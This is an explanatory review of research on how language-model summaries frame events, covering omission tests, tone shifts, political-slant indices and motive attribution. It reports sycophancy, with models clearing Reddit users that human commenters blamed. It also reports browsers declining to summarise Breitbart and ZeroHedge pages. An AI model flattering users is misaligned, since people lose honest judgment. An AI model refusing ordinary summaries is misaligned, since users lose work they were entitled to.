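The simplest remedy is to list the important facts in the source and ask a grader whether each one appears in the summary. *COVERAGE-TRACE* (Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs, 2026) instead uses an indirect method. It alters one fact in the source, leaves the summary unchanged, and measures how much this lowers the probability a language model assigns to the summary. Suppose a source and its summary both say that nearly three quarters of primary schools are doing well. Changing the source to "nearly two thirds" should make the summary less probable, because the two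 no longer match. A summary that says only "a large share of primary schools" should be affected much less.

To measure this, the researchers give a model the source and a request for a faithful summary. They then feed it the existing summary one token at a time, recording the probability it assigns to each token. The calculation is

change = average log-probability of the summary's tokens with the original source − average log-probability with the altered source

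In an invented example, an average of −1.20 with the original source and −1.45 with the altered one gives a change of 0.25, which suggests that the summary uses the fact. Averages of −1.30 and −1.32 give a change of 0.02, so the summary probably omits it. Because a single replacement can give an odd result, the full method averages over up to three, such as "two thirds", "one half" and "one third". The scoring model needn't be the one that wrote the summary, so a tester could use an open model to examine summaries from a commercial one.

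Karkehabadi and colleagues tested the method on 80 pairs of summaries from QMSum, a collection of meeting transcripts with human summaries. One summary in each pair contained a chosen fact, and the other was a minimally edited copy without it. They report AUROC, the probability that the method gives a higher omission score to a randomly chosen summary that lacks the fact than to a randomly chosen one that includes it. Guessing would give 0.5. The method's AUROC ranged from 0.764 to 0.825 across the four open models used for scoring, while the best method that simply compared the texts reached 0.640.

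Some of the checks supported this result. When the researchers paired each summary with an alteration meant for a different one, the score dropped to between 0.533 and 0.553. Deleting an unrelated passage produced scores close to 0.5. Deleting the target fact worked about as well as replacing it once, so choosing the replacements carefully may not add much beyond the averaging. An audit found construction errors in 12 of the 80 pairs, but removing those pairs barely changed the scores.

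To check the effect of wording, the researchers also replaced facts with paraphrases that kept their meaning, and subtracted the effect of those edits. The adjusted score was only 0.591 to 0.624. In one case, changing "simple" to "complex" in the source correctly separated the two summaries, but using the synonym "straightforward" reversed their order. Much of the signal apparently comes from shared words, so a summary that reports the colleague's account in different words might appear to omit it.

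The method also did best on the facts that matter least for charity. Using a single replacement and Falcon-7B, it scored 0.888 on quantities, 0.766 on qualifications and 0.719 on reasons for decisions, though each group had only 20 to 24 pairs. Motives are closer to reasons than to quantities, and they would probably add a further difficulty, because changing a fact about motive changes how plausible the whole story is. If the source were changed to say that the official did *not* know about the inquiry, a summary calling the deletion routine might become more probable even if it never mentioned the colleague.

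Someone also has to choose which facts to test, which Karkehabadi and colleagues' method does not cover. A missing fact is evidence of framing only if its absence favours one reading. For the emails, a tester could alter the official's explanation and the colleague's account separately and see whether a model's summaries consistently depend more on one than the other.

### How often summaries change the tone of their source

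Alessa, Somane and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content*, measured framing more coarsely. They asked GPT-4o-mini to label the source text and then the summary as positive, negative or neutral, and counted every case where the two labels differed. Six models summarised 1,000 news interviews and 1,000 Amazon product reviews. On average, 26.42 percent of the summaries changed the label, but the rate varied a great deal:

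| Model | News interviews | Product reviews |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 24.8% | 16.0% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 22.1% | 14.9% |
| Llama-3-8B | 21.9% | 14.5% |
| Phi-3-mini | 26.2% | 34.5% |
| Qwen3-4B | 45.9% | 27.8% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 41.9% | 26.5% |

The headline figure is the unweighted average of these twelve numbers. An earlier version of the paper, *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?* (2025), covered only the first four models and gave 21.86 percent. Qwen and Gemma, which the researchers added after a reviewer asked for them, changed the tone of news interviews almost twice as often as the others. The sample has too few models and too many small ones to show a trend, but it gives no sign that newer models are more faithful.

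Few of the changes were large. The earlier version breaks down the results for the first four models. In news interviews, the most common changes were from negative to neutral (9 to 13 percent of summaries) and from neutral to negative (7 to 9 percent), so these models added negativity nearly as often as they removed it. Fewer than 1 percent went from negative to positive or the reverse. In product reviews, the models most often turned a positive review into a neutral summary.

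Grader error could explain part of this. Alessa and colleagues compared GPT-4o-mini's labels with the star ratings on 500 Amazon reviews, and they matched 92 percent of the time. If the grader were wrong about 8 percent of the sources and, independently, 8 percent of the summaries, the labels would differ in about 15 percent of cases even if no summary had changed anything. Three of the six models have roughly that rate on product reviews. Grader error probably contributes less than this calculation suggests, since the grader is likely to mislabel a review and its summary in the same way. The much higher rates for news interviews are harder to explain by grader error, though the researchers don't report a similar accuracy check for interviews.

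A summary's tone is also a poor measure of how it frames an event. Card and colleagues warned in 2015 that framing is often more complex than positive or negative sentiment. A summary could describe the email affair in neutral language and still leave out the official's explanation. It could also be more negative than the original because it puts more emphasis on the seriousness of the inquiry, without suggesting that she did anything wrong. Changes in tone can still matter to readers. In the study's purchase experiment, people were more willing to buy a product when the summary was more positive than the review it was based on.

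A reviewer of Alessa and colleagues' paper objected that it didn't compare the models with human summarisers. They accepted that their study can't show whether people would do better or worse, but replied that nobody could hire enough people to write summaries on the scale that models do, so the practical question is whether the models' changes are acceptable. That is reasonable for a company deciding whether to use a model, but without a human comparison, the 26.42 percent figure isn't evidence that models add a frame that human summaries lack.

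Xia and colleagues collected 41,331 summaries of American political news from Chrome, Edge and Perplexity's Comet browser in February and March 2026, and also used the source article as the reference point. On average, 30.8 percent of articles with a left or right slant received more neutral summaries, and 94.7 percent of neutral articles received neutral summaries. Their headline figure for added slant, 2.6 percent, seems to be the average of the leftward and rightward shifts. Their grader, GPT-5.2, matched human labels for slant in only 80 percent of a small sample, so rates of added slant this low are within its margin of error. *Left, Right, or Center?* (Kennedy, Parker and colleagues, 2026) found a similar shift toward the political centre in summaries by nine models.

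The browsers also toned down the anger in 56.1 percent of articles that expressed it, and added anger to only 2.3 percent of those that didn't. The changes to fear were less one-sided. The browsers reduced it in 21.2 percent of fearful articles and added it to 11.7 percent of the others. In an average summary, about 15 percent of the sentences contained something that the article neither supported nor contradicted, often background information that tended to be accurate. Even accurate background can easily add a frame. For example, a true sentence about an earlier scandal in the official's department would make the deleted emails look much worse.

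These calmer, more neutral summaries seem to conflict with Pastorino and Moosavi's finding that large models frame more than people do. Newer models may frame less, but the two studies also made different comparisons, one with full news articles and the other with single sentences written by journalists. Almost any short summary will drop an article's angry quotations and colourful details, so it can be more neutral than the article and still have more of a frame than a journalist's single sentence. A journalist writing summaries as long as the browsers' might tone the articles down just as much.

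## How is a summary's stance or political slant scored?

Researchers usually score a summary's stance by choosing a target, such as a person or a party, and asking a grader whether the text is for the target, against it or neutral. For political slant, they may instead label the whole text as left, centre or right, or check whether it resembles summaries that a model wrote for one party's side. Studies of news summaries since 2024 have reported a lean toward the Democrats, hardly any lean, a drift toward the centre or a shortage of centrist text. They probably disagree in large part because they used different graders and reference points.

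### Stance needs a target

Stance detection is a standard task that involves deciding whether a text is for, against or neutral toward a named target. It differs from sentiment analysis, which measures only whether the language is positive or negative overall. The survey *Large Language Models for Subjective Language Understanding* (2025) gives the example "The policy is harsh but necessary", which is negative in tone but supports the policy.

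A report can be sad without blaming anyone. "Families who had hoped the emails would explain everything wept when they heard the folder was gone" is very negative, but it takes no position on the official who deleted it. "Efficient as ever, the official had the folder gone two days before anyone could ask for it" sounds almost cheerful, but it makes her look much worse.

If the official is the target, stance roughly measures how charitable a summary is to her. A grader would probably label the uncharitable email summary as against her and the charitable one as neutral or mildly in favour. Some studies of political slant already score stance toward specific targets. Xia and colleagues, for example, scored their browser summaries separately for stance toward Democrats and toward Republicans. On a small sample, their grader agreed with a human annotator 92 percent of the time for Democrats and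 82 percent for Republicans.

Huang, Maab and Yamagishi (2026), in *When Bigger Isn't Better*, scored a narrower target, the sentiment toward individual names. They had 13 open-weight models combine several news articles about the same event into one summary. They took the two names that came up most often in both the articles and the summary, and compared the sentiment toward each name in the articles with that in the summary. They also tried four prompts meant to make the summaries fairer. These shifted the measures of overall political balance, sometimes a lot, but barely changed the sentiment toward named people and organisations. With these prompts, the summaries also included a smaller share of the names in the articles. In the email case, asking for fairness could therefore backfire if the summary leaves out the colleague's name.

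Stance toward the official can also be a misleading measure of charity. "She deletes things without thinking and should never have been in charge of records" is clearly against her, yet it gives her an innocent motive. A neutral label fits both an open summary that reports both accounts and "An official deleted a folder of emails", which favours her by leaving out the inquiry. And when a summary quotes the colleague, a grader may mistake the colleague's attitude for the summary's.

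A better target might be a claim about the event, since stance detection can use claims as well as people as targets. If the target is "the official deleted the emails to hide them", the sentence about her thoughtlessness counts as disagreeing with the claim, and therefore as charitable to her. A tester could add a second target, such as "the official did something wrong", to score blame separately from motive.

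Graders may also find it harder to judge the direction of a stance than to detect one. *Can Decision Models Understand Stance?* (2026) reports that Jev, a model designed for structured decisions, was relatively good at separating neutral texts from the rest but made more mistakes about whether a text was for or against its target. If other graders share this weakness, a test's count of open summaries will be more reliable than its charity score, which depends on direction.

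### Roles and verbs

Entity framing describes how a text portrays someone by giving them a role in the story. SemEval-2025 Task 10, a competition in which research teams labelled the same news articles, covered five languages and used three main roles, each divided into finer ones: protagonist, antagonist and innocent. For example, one article mentioned Bill Gates's spending on climate work but dwelt on his carbon footprint and called a BBC interview with him "carefully constructed". It cast him as an antagonist, specifically as a deceiver and as corrupt.

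On the English articles, the best system chose the right main role 95 percent of the time, but got both levels exactly right only 41 percent of the time. *Fane at SemEval-2025 Task 10* (2025) describes the sixth-placed system, which scored 89 and 34 percent. The organisers' simple baseline scored 29 and 4 percent. So the systems usually identified the villain but often got the kind of villain wrong. The kind often determines how charitable a description is, because calling the official dishonest is harsher than calling her out of her depth.

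While developing their system, the Fane team tried giving GPT-4o summaries of the articles in place of the full text. They had a model write the summaries with two different prompts. One asked for a neutral account of the person's involvement, and the other asked the model to preserve the article's framing and emphasise positive or negative actions. GPT-4o then identified the main role correctly in:

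- 93 percent of cases from the full article
- 95 percent from the frame-preserving summary
- 69 percent from the neutral summary

The team dropped the neutral summaries because they wanted the most accurate labels. For a study of summaries, the drop to 69 percent is the interesting result because it suggests that changing the prompt can remove much of an article's portrayal of someone. The figure isn't the share of framing that survived, because the bare facts sometimes suggest a role. The scheme also has no role for a person whom the text doesn't judge, so GPT-4o had to choose one anyway, as it would with an open summary of the deleted emails. The team didn't try a plain "summarise this" prompt, which would have shown whether the model's default was closer to the neutral summary or the frame-preserving one.

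Connotation frames apply a similar idea to single verbs. In *Connotation Frames* (2016), Rashkin, Singh and Choi use the example "x violated y". The verb presents x as an antagonist and y as a victim, and implies that y was valuable and that something bad happened to it. In the same way, "wiped" implies that the official's folder held something of value. A tester could count such verbs easily, and anyone could check the count. But the count would miss what a summary leaves out and the order in which it presents events. Verbs also change their connotations with context. For example, "wiped" wouldn't suggest wrongdoing if a technician wiped an old laptop before selling it.

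### The polarization index

To measure political slant in default summaries, Vijay, Priyanshu and KhudaBukhsh (2024), in *When Neutral Summaries are not that Neutral*, collected 20,344 news articles on abortion, guns, healthcare, immigration and LGBTQ+ rights in the United States. They asked four models for three summaries of each article: one favouring the Democrats, one favouring the Republicans, and a default one with no side specified. They then trained classifiers to tell the default summaries from the partisan ones. A classifier that does this badly has found the two kinds of text hard to distinguish. Their polarization index is

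P = accuracy at separating default from pro-Democratic summaries − accuracy at separating default from pro-Republican summaries

On average, the classifiers distinguished the default summaries from the pro-Democratic ones with 55.45 percent accuracy and from the pro-Republican ones with 57.99 percent accuracy. Guessing would give 50 percent. P is the first accuracy minus the second, so P = 55.45 − 57.99 = −2.54 percentage points. The default summaries were slightly harder to tell from the pro-Democratic ones, so a negative P indicates a Democratic lean, and a positive P would indicate a Republican one.

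The full results by model and topic average −2.83, a Democratic lean. LLaMA-7B had the strongest overall lean (−4.86), followed by PaLM-2 (−3.95), Mistral-7B (−2.46) and Vicuna-7B (−0.04). The strongest lean on a single topic was PaLM-2's on guns (−9.49). In a shorter version of the paper, published in 2025, Vijay and colleagues describe the Democratic lean as consistent across all topics and models. The full results don't quite support that, because Vicuna leaned slightly Republican on guns (+1.33) and healthcare (+0.75).

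In an example from the shorter version, a model summarised a report on hoax calls about school shootings in New Mexico. Its default summary said that the incidents "highlight the urgent need for gun control", much like its pro-Democratic summary. Most readers would call that editorial comment, but it can't have been typical. The accuracies were so close to 50 percent that either most of the partisan summaries barely differed from the default ones or the classifiers were poor at spotting the difference.

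A more basic weakness of the index is that it compares the default summaries with the model's own idea of partisan writing. For example, the pro-Democratic summary of the New Mexico story contains the phrase "As a democrat newspaper", which immediately reveals its slant. If a model used more such phrases in its pro-Republican summaries, the classifier would separate those more easily from the default summaries, and P would be negative even if the default summaries were balanced.

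Differences in length could have a similar effect. LLaMA's pro-Republican summaries were about 15 words longer than its default ones, and its pro-Democratic summaries only about 10 words longer. PaLM-2's pro-Republican summaries were closer in length to its default ones than its pro-Democratic summaries were, but P was still strongly negative, so length isn't the whole explanation.

P is also not adjusted for the slant of the articles, so a faithful summary of an article in favour of gun control would count toward a Democratic lean.

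Zhang, Mao and Cambria (2025), in *A Multifaceted Analysis of Social Biases in Large Language Models*, avoided both problems by using real partisan news as the comparison. They asked versions of Qwen, DeepSeek, Gemini and GPT for neutral summaries of 1,018 reports by centrist outlets, then measured how similar each summary was to a left-leaning and a right-leaning outlet's report of the same event. Most summaries were about equally similar to both. Gemini's summaries were closer to the right-leaning reports than GPT's were by 0.005 on the similarity scale, a standardised difference of 0.14, which is below the conventional threshold of 0.2 for a "small" difference.

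This is reassuring, although the measure may miss a subtle slant. It converts each text to a list of numbers representing its overall meaning, and the three email summaries would probably have almost identical lists. The prompt also asked for neutrality, so the study didn't test what the models do by default.

### Toward the centre or away from it?

Kennedy and colleagues reported that models drift toward the centre. They used 1,000 articles labelled left, centre or right by AllSides, a company that rates media bias. Nine models summarised each article in about 100 tokens under four prompts, which asked for a faithful, left-leaning, centrist or right-leaning summary. Gemini 3 Pro then labelled every summary. For the five commercial models, the table shows how often Gemini's label matched the article's AllSides label for faithful summaries, or the requested slant for the others.

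| Model | Faithful | Left | Centre | Right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 42.6% | 84.5% | 97.4% | 61.3% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 40.9% | 51.9% | 95.2% | 32.4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 43.5% | 64.4% | 95.2% | 52.7% |
| GPT-5 | 43.1% | 88.8% | 93.6% | 60.5% |
| Grok 4 | 44.2% | 95.3% | 92.4% | 83.4% |

When a label didn't match, Gemini had usually chosen "centre". Kennedy and colleagues call this centre-collapse and suggest that cautious safety training may cause it, but they didn't test that explanation. The open-weight models were especially poor at writing right-leaning summaries, with a match rate of 17 percent at best.

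The faithful summaries are the closest to a default. Their match of about 43 percent is weak evidence that the models removed most of the slant, because Gemini also had trouble labelling full articles. In a separate test on 12,000 articles, split evenly between the three labels, its kappa with AllSides was only 0.205. Chance agreement in such a sample is one third, so about 47 percent of Gemini's labels were correct. It chose "centre" too often in that test too.

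The match was therefore about 47 percent for full articles and 41 to 44 percent for faithful summaries by the commercial models. The comparison is rough because the two tests used different articles, but it suggests that summarising removed little of the slant Gemini could detect in full articles. Most of the apparent loss of slant may come from Gemini's tendency to answer "centre", or from articles that were less partisan than their labels.

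The results for steered summaries are easier to trust, because they show that Gemini can recognise a strong slant. For every model, Gemini's rating matched the intended slant more often when the summary was steered left than when it was steered right. Either the models write less convincing conservative summaries or Gemini is worse at recognising them, and scoring the same summaries with another grader would help to decide which.

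Huang and colleagues found the opposite of centre-collapse. They gave 13 models equal numbers of left, centre and right articles about an event, with a plain request for a summary. Only 4 to 22 percent of the output was classed as centrist, and 38 to 66 percent as right-leaning. The grader was a small classifier that other researchers had trained to recognise political ideology in news articles. Huang and colleagues compared its results with an ideal of one third for each category, rather than with its labels for the source articles. If the classifier rarely labels anything as centrist, even a balanced summary would look polarised.

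The two studies also used different models and tasks, so the difference in graders may not explain the whole contradiction. Testing this would take little work: both graders could be run on the same summaries and their source articles.

Xia and colleagues applied the same grader to each article and its summary. This reduces the effect of any bias towards "centre", because the grader will tend to show that bias for both. The results differed by product. Microsoft's Edge made 53 percent of right-leaning articles more neutral, compared with 34 percent of left-leaning ones. There was no significant gap for Chrome (28 percent of right-leaning articles and 30 percent of left-leaning ones) or Comet (19 and 21 percent).

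Summaries can reduce hostility towards both parties and still change the balance between them. The sample contained 4,203 articles hostile to Republicans and 2,136 hostile to Democrats, a ratio of about 2.0. On average, the browsers neutralised 22.6 percent of the articles hostile to Republicans and 33.3 percent of those hostile to Democrats. Ignoring the few neutral articles that gained a stance, that leaves about 3,250 summaries hostile to Republicans and 1,420 hostile to Democrats, a ratio of about 2.3. The summaries would contain less hostility overall, but a slightly larger share of it would be aimed at Republicans.

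Scores like these also leave out pages that a product declines to summarise. Xia and colleagues had planned to include pages from Breitbart and ZeroHedge, but the browsers consistently declined to summarise them.

### Tests of articles and paired requests

Some of the largest reported slants come from tasks other than summarising. In *Fair or Framed?*, Yoo and Shin (2025) had seven models write 10,850 news articles on 31 political topics, each based on ten short statements by invented supporters of the left or the right. Even when the statements were split five to five, only 11 percent of the articles were neutral on average. Across all the articles, 62 percent of those by DeepSeek's model leaned left, and 47 percent of those by GPT-4o leaned right. In an earlier test that made it choose between two statements, GPT-4o had picked the left-leaning one 98 percent of the time, so its choices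 poorly predicted the slant of its articles.

The prompt may account for much of the missing neutrality, because it told the models to act as a journalist "not obligated to maintain neutrality", which a request for a plain summary would not do. Yoo and Shin argue that the bias came from the models, since the models differed from one another and none produced equal numbers of left, neutral and right articles. The differences are good evidence that the models have different tendencies, because they all had the same prompt. But that prompt could have lowered the share of neutral articles for every model.

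Their most worrying finding for summaries is that 33 to 38 percent of the quotations reversed the speaker's political side, even though the models were told not to distort what people said. In the email case, a comparable error would be to present the colleague as vouching for the official. The rate may be very different for summaries, since the models were writing opinionated articles from fragments of interviews. A tester could easily check for such errors by comparing each quotation with the source.

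The developers' own tests mostly examine how a model responds to people who already have a political view. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes about 500 questions, made up of 100 topics with five versions each, from "liberal charged" to "conservative charged". A neutral question about the border asks what role it plays in security, humanitarian concerns and the economy, while a charged conservative one says that the country is "being invaded". A grader, GPT-5 thinking, scored the responses from 0 to 1 on five kinds of bias:

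- dismissing the user's viewpoint
- amplifying the user's political stance
- presenting political opinions as the model's own
- covering one legitimate perspective more than others
- refusing a political question without good reason

The worst overall scores were 0.138 for o3 and 0.107 for GPT-4o, and the two GPT-5 models scored about 30 percent lower than their predecessors. Bias was rare on neutral questions and moderate on charged ones, and charged liberal questions had the largest effect. These scores are more than a year old, and the grader came from the same company as the models.

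OpenAI also estimated that less than 0.01 percent of all ChatGPT responses show signs of political bias. That figure is hard to interpret because most conversations have nothing to do with politics. If 1 percent of responses were political, for example, up to 1 percent of those could be biased.

Of the five kinds of bias, uneven coverage is the most relevant to summaries, and OpenAI lists it among the three most common. For example, a summary of the emails might omit the colleague. Two of the other kinds depend on the user's opinion, which a plain request for a summary doesn't reveal. The test excluded web search, so it doesn't cover how ChatGPT selects and condenses news it finds online.

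Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* uses 1,350 pairs of prompts. Each pair makes matching requests from opposing political sides, and a grader judges whether the model handled them equally well. As a check, GPT-5 regraded a sample of 250 prompts that Claude had graded. The two graders disagreed most about Llama 4. GPT-5 sometimes passed pairs that Claude marked as uneven. In some of these, one response helped the user and the other only remarked that the issue was complex. In others, both responses were helpful, but one had better evidence and more developed arguments. Because the two graders can apply the same instructions differently, an even-handedness score depends partly on which of them produced it.

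Paired requests can't measure a model's default reading, because each request tells the model which side to take. Suppose a model writes equally good speeches defending and accusing the official, but hints at a cover-up 80 times out of 100 when asked only to summarise the story. It would get a perfect score for even-handedness, because the test doesn't include the summary. To measure the default reading, the tester would have to add a third request to each pair, with the source text and no side specified, and score the result for charity as well as political slant.

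## Do models read people's motives more charitably than humans do?

Language models give more charitable ratings than people do to someone who reports a colleague's fraud, but not consistently to someone who keeps quiet about it. Two studies published in 2026 found this using survey questions and short written explanations about two similar stories, but neither asked for a summary. In other research, older models often excused the person telling a story, and some newer ones seem to do so less.

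### How psychologists measure suspicion

Hostile attribution bias is the tendency to interpret ambiguous behaviour as deliberately hostile. The psychologist Kenneth Dodge and others have studied it since about 1980. A driver with a strong bias who gets cut off in traffic, for example, assumes the other driver did it on purpose. In *Automated scoring of the Ambiguous Intentions Hostility Questionnaire*, Lyu, Combs and colleagues (2025) cite a review of 41 studies that linked the bias to aggressive behaviour.

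The questionnaire in their title contains 15 short stories about unpleasant situations. Five describe deliberate acts, five describe accidents and five are ambiguous. In one story, you walk past a group of teenagers and hear them laugh. Respondents rate from 1 to 5 how angry they would be and how much they would blame the other person, and rate from 1 to 6 whether the person acted on purpose. They also write down why they think the person did it and how they would react, and trained raters score these answers for hostility and aggression. "They were making fun of my coat" would get a higher hostility score than "somebody told a joke".

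Scoring by hand is slow, so Lyu and colleagues trained two older language models on answers from 84 people and tested them on answers from another 86. The better model's hostility scores correlated at 0.93 with the average of the two human raters, whose scores correlated at about 0.88 with each other. A correlation wouldn't reveal a model that was always too harsh, but the average scores also matched, at 1.90 for people with brain injuries and 1.71 for the comparison group. On a separate set of answers from students, the model's correlation with human raters for ambiguous stories was only 0.75, compared with 0.87 between the raters.

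Lyu and colleagues used the models only as graders and didn't ask them why the teenagers were laughing. To measure how a model itself interprets motives, researchers can give it a questionnaire that people have already answered.

### The physician who reports a fraud

Wu and Dreher (2026) did this in *Human-like moral judgments conceal divergent motive attributions in large language models*. In their story, a hospital physician, Dr Schmitt, bills a health insurer for services that nobody provided. A colleague, Dr Bauer, finds out. Depending on the version, Dr Bauer tells nobody, the hospital's compliance department, the authorities or a national newspaper, and no version includes a reason for that choice.

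Respondents rate 12 statements about Dr Bauer's motives from 1 (strongly disagree) to 6 (strongly agree). There are three statements for each of four motives:

- duty, such as "wanted to do the right thing"
- helping, such as "wanted to help others"
- self-interest, such as "wanted to gain an advantage for themselves"
- hostility, such as "wanted to make others look bad"

They also rate 16 traits, such as honesty and loyalty, which combine into a score for moral character.

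The human ratings came from earlier research by Franziska Brotzeller and colleagues. In one sample, 125 people read the story as a recent event in their own team. In another, 742 people read it as something they had heard about later. Wu and Dreher collected 200 responses per version from each of five models: DeepSeek-V3, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Llama 3.1 8B and gpt-oss-120b.

The models ranked Dr Bauer's character in broadly the same order as people did. People gave the highest scores when Dr Bauer reported the fraud to the hospital or the authorities, lower scores for going to the newspaper and the lowest for silence. For the smaller sample, the correlations between the human and model averages were all at least 0.90, but each was based on only four averages, which is very few. Llama's correlation was 0.92 even though it scored the silent Dr Bauer (4.09) and the one who went to the newspaper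 (4.08) almost the same.

The motive ratings differed much more. Averaged over the four versions, the models rated helping 1.13 points higher than the smaller human sample did, and hostility 1.07 points lower. They also rated duty 0.70 points higher and self-interest 0.91 points lower. The published averages for the larger sample give similar gaps, of about 1.2 points for helping and 1.0 for hostility.

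The difference was most striking when Dr Bauer went to the newspaper. People in the smaller sample gave hostility an average of 3.68, slightly above the middle of the scale, and helping 2.80. The models' averages ranged from 1.32 to 2.63 for hostility and from 3.04 to 5.16 for helping. People apparently suspected that Dr Bauer partly wanted to hurt someone, and the models' ratings show much less of that suspicion.

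People also rated helping about the same whether or not Dr Bauer spoke up. Every model rated it higher, by 0.65 to 3.52 points, when Dr Bauer spoke up. The human result makes sense because the fraud cost an insurer money and the story doesn't mention harm to any patient.

People who saw more hostility in Dr Bauer tended to give lower scores for character. This correlation was weaker in four of the five models. This may be partly because the models' hostility ratings were nearly all low, and so little variation tends to weaken any correlation.

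These ratings are limited evidence of how models read motives by default, because Wu and Dreher instructed each model to answer as a member of the public from Germany with a specified age, gender and student status. The test therefore measured how well models imitate survey respondents. Changing those details barely affected the ratings, which suggests that the models would answer similarly without them, but Wu and Dreher didn't test this. They also instructed the models to use only the information given, which could discourage guesses about hidden malice. But that instruction should also discourage guesses about kindness, and the models still made many of them.

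### Newer models and free text

The pattern also appears in more recent models. In *Large language models underrepresent malice and overreport virtue*, Wu and Shi (2026) gave the same story to Gemma 4 12B and four Claude models (Haiku 5.5, Sonnet 5.5, Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1), and asked about one statement at a time. In all three versions in which Dr Bauer reported the fraud, every model rated helping higher than people did, and self-interest and hostility lower.

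The Claude models' hostility ratings were between 0.08 and 1.71 points below the human ones, depending on the model and the version. Their duty ratings were within 0.4 points of the human ones when Dr Bauer went to the hospital or the authorities, but 0.47 to 1.21 points higher when Dr Bauer went to the newspaper. Wu received support from an Anthropic research programme, but according to the paper, the company had no role in the study's design or analysis.

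Asking respondents to rate malice suggests it to them, but free-text answers can show whether they would have thought of it anyway. Brotzeller and colleagues asked 201 people to explain the behaviour of an insurance employee, called Stephan in one version, whose colleagues had given customers misleading advice. Stephan either kept quiet or reported them. Wu and Shi later gave Gemma the same story and had it complete the sentence "Stephan acted this way because he wanted to" 100 times for each choice. Claude Sonnet 5.5 then labelled the motives in both sets of answers without being told which were human.

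They also ran two variations with Gemma alone. One added a sentence that gave Stephan a grudge against his colleagues, and the other an irrelevant sentence about him moving an armchair. The table shows how many answers named a hostile motive.

| What Stephan did | People | Gemma | Gemma, armchair added | Gemma, grudge added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kept quiet | 8.5% | 0% | 0% | 69% |
| Reported internally | 11.8% | 0% | 0% | 61% |
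| Told the regulator | 9.3% | 0% | 0% | 55% |
| Told a newspaper | 16.3% | 1% | 7% | 93% |

Based on the human percentages, about 23 of the 201 people came up with a hostile motive when the story gave no reason for one, compared with one of Gemma's 400 completions. Gemma can produce a hostile explanation, since it did so in most completions once the story included a grudge. No people read that version, so we can't tell whether Gemma reacted to the grudge more or less strongly than they would have.

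In the email case, the colleague's remark might have the same effect as the grudge. A model that never suggests the official had a bad motive when the source only reports the deletion might readily do so when the source adds that she knew about the inquiry.

The free-text results are much less reliable for benign motives than for the near-absence of hostile ones. Wu and Shi kept only the first sentence of each completion, which left little room for a second motive. When Stephan told the regulator, Gemma's percentages for the four motives add up to only 58, so at least 42 of the 100 completions named none of them. Adding the armchair sentence raised the share of completions that mentioned duty from 35 to 72 percent when Stephan reported internally, but lowered it from 35 to 9 percent when he told the regulator. Since an irrelevant sentence can change it that much, Gemma's rate of mentioning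 duty doesn't measure anything stable.

### Is "charitable" the right word?

Gemma rated the silent Dr Bauer lower than people did on all four motives. Its ratings were lower for malice, but also for duty (by 0.37 points) and helping (by 0.85). Wu and Shi write that their results are consistent with a model that is "charitable by default", but these ratings don't fit that description well. Wu and Shi acknowledge that Gemma doesn't rate everyone kindly.

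The five older models disagreed with one another about the silent physician. These are their average ratings from Wu and Dreher's study, next to those of the 125-person sample:

| Rater | Duty | Helping | Self-interest | Hostility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 2.37 | 3.24 | 3.80 | 2.06 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 3.98 | 3.10 | 3.05 | 1.38 |
| GPT-4o | 2.26 | 2.27 | 2.73 | 1.61 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.01 | 2.96 | 4.78 | 1.06 |
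| Llama 3.1 8B | 4.88 | 3.77 | 2.14 | 1.55 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 1.74 | 1.75 | 4.64 | 1.84 |

DeepSeek and Llama rated motives more charitably than people did, with higher ratings for duty and lower ones for self-interest. Gemini and gpt-oss were harsher than people, and Gemini nearly ruled out duty as a reason for staying silent. GPT-4o and Gemma rated everything lower than people did. The only consistent difference from the human ratings is that every model rated hostility lower.

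One possible explanation is that some models base their motive ratings on whether they think the act was right. They would then assume that someone who reports fraud means well and that someone who keeps quiet is selfish. People seem more willing to judge the motive separately from the act. When Dr Bauer went to the newspaper, they gave a fairly high rating for duty (4.08) but still suspected hostility. Neither study tested this explanation, but a researcher could do so with stories in which someone does the right thing for a probably selfish reason, or the wrong thing for a probably kind one.

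These results are also a poor guide to how a model would summarise the deleted emails. In the email story, the colleague is most like Dr Bauer, because he or she reports something damaging about someone else. The official is closer to Dr Schmitt, whose motives neither study asked about. A model that reads whistleblowers' motives charitably might accept the colleague's account and therefore write an *uncharitable* summary of the official. Both studies also relied on whistleblowing stories, so a model might treat a late payment or a missed meeting quite differently.

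The human ratings are only a reference point. People may be too suspicious of whistleblowers, in which case the models' ratings could be closer to the truth about real whistleblowers' motives.

### Does the person telling the story get the benefit of the doubt?

People often ask models about their own conflicts, and reading the user's motives charitably can mean reading the other person's uncharitably. Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Social Sycophancy*, using posts from r/AmITheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. They tested models on advice and verdicts, not summaries.

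In one post, the user couldn't find a bin in a park and left bags of rubbish on a tree branch. The top human comment blamed the user, saying that visitors to a park without bins should take their rubbish home. GPT-4o cleared the user and called the "intention to clean up after yourselves" commendable. Across 2,000 posts where the top comment found the user at fault, eight models cleared the user 42 percent of the time on average. The rates for individual models ranged from 18 to 65 percent.

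Some of those verdicts may reflect honest disagreement. In *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy*, Isley, Gaebler and colleagues (2026) had people judge similar posts. Even when the top comment and a model both blamed the user, participants disagreed 27 percent of the time.

Cheng and colleagues addressed this problem in *ELEPHANT* (2026), the later version of their work, by presenting each conflict from both sides. GPT-4o rewrote 1,591 posts, in which readers had sided with the user, from the other person's point of view. The models then had to judge each narrator "at fault" or "not at fault". On average, the 11 models cleared both narrators in 48 percent of the pairs. A model with a consistent view of each conflict should rarely do this, but some cases are defensible. The rewritten story may contain new excuses, and a model that thinks neither person did anything very wrong has to answer "not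 at fault" for both because it has only two options.

Isley and colleagues found much less of this in newer models. They gave models each post in the user's own words and again as a neutral third-person account. A pair scored 1 if the third-person account led to more blame, 0 if it led to less, and 0.5 if the verdict stayed the same. An average of 0.5 means the first-person account gave the user no advantage. GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash scored between 0.47 and 0.50. Llama 4 Scout scored 0.56, so the first-person version received the milder verdict 12 percentage points more often than the harsher one.

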